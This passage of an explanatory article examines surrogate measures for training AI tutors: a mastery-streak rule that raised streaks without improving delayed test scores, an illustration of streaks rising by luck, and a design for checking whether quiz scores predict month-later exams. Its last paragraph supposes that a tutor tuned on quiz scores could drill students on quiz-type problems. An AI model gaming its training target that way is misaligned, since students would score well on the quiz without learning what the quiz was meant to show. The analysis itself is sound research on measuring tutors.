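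A surrogate can correlate with an outcome without being a reliable guide to whether an intervention improves it. Students at NUMI who get three questions in a row right probably remember more than those who don't, because strong students tend to do both. But the mastery rule raised the share of students who reached the streak by 28.7 percentage points without improving scores on the delayed test. The estimate is consistent with a benefit of up to about half of what an ordinary practice session added, but not with the large gain that the increase in streaks would have suggested.

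Luck might explain much of this. A student with a 50% chance of getting each question right has a 25% chance of getting three in a row within five questions, and a 51% chance within ten. In the first exercise, students completed about five questions without the rule and about ten with it. Doubling the number of attempts could have raised the share of students with a streak by about 26 percentage points even if nobody had learned anything. This is only an illustration, because real students' chances varied and averaged below 50%. But a reward based on streaks would have the same weakness, since it could rise with more attempts even without more learning.

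Another measure from the same study better matched what students later remembered. After a mistake, students with the AI tutor were 8.5 points more likely to get the next question right, and they remembered slightly more a week later. This is encouraging for Scarlatos and colleagues' method of rewarding predicted correct replies, but it is only one comparison. The tutor also affected which students made mistakes, and some of the improvement came from hints that students asked for before answering.

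The Taipei algorithm is a more practical success. Its reward was also a surrogate, since it measured only how well a problem's difficulty matched the student's skill, and optimizing for it raised exam scores. But if scores rose because students spent longer practicing, the surrogate worked for a different reason than its designers expected, and it might not work for students who have no certificate to earn.

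To validate a surrogate properly, a developer would need many experiments that measure both outcomes. Suppose the developer compares 20 pairs of tutors, giving students a quiz the next day and an exam a month later. If the differences in quiz scores within each pair are roughly proportional to the differences in exam scores, the quiz is a reasonable thing to train on. With 393 students in each group, this would take 15,720 students, fewer than are taking part in Estonia. The developer could check ratings the same way by also asking students which tutor they preferred, which would cost almost nothing extra and show whether the tutors they liked taught them more.

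The developer would have to repeat the month-later exam after tuning, because a tutor trained to raise quiz scores could learn to drill students on the kinds of fraction problems on the quiz.
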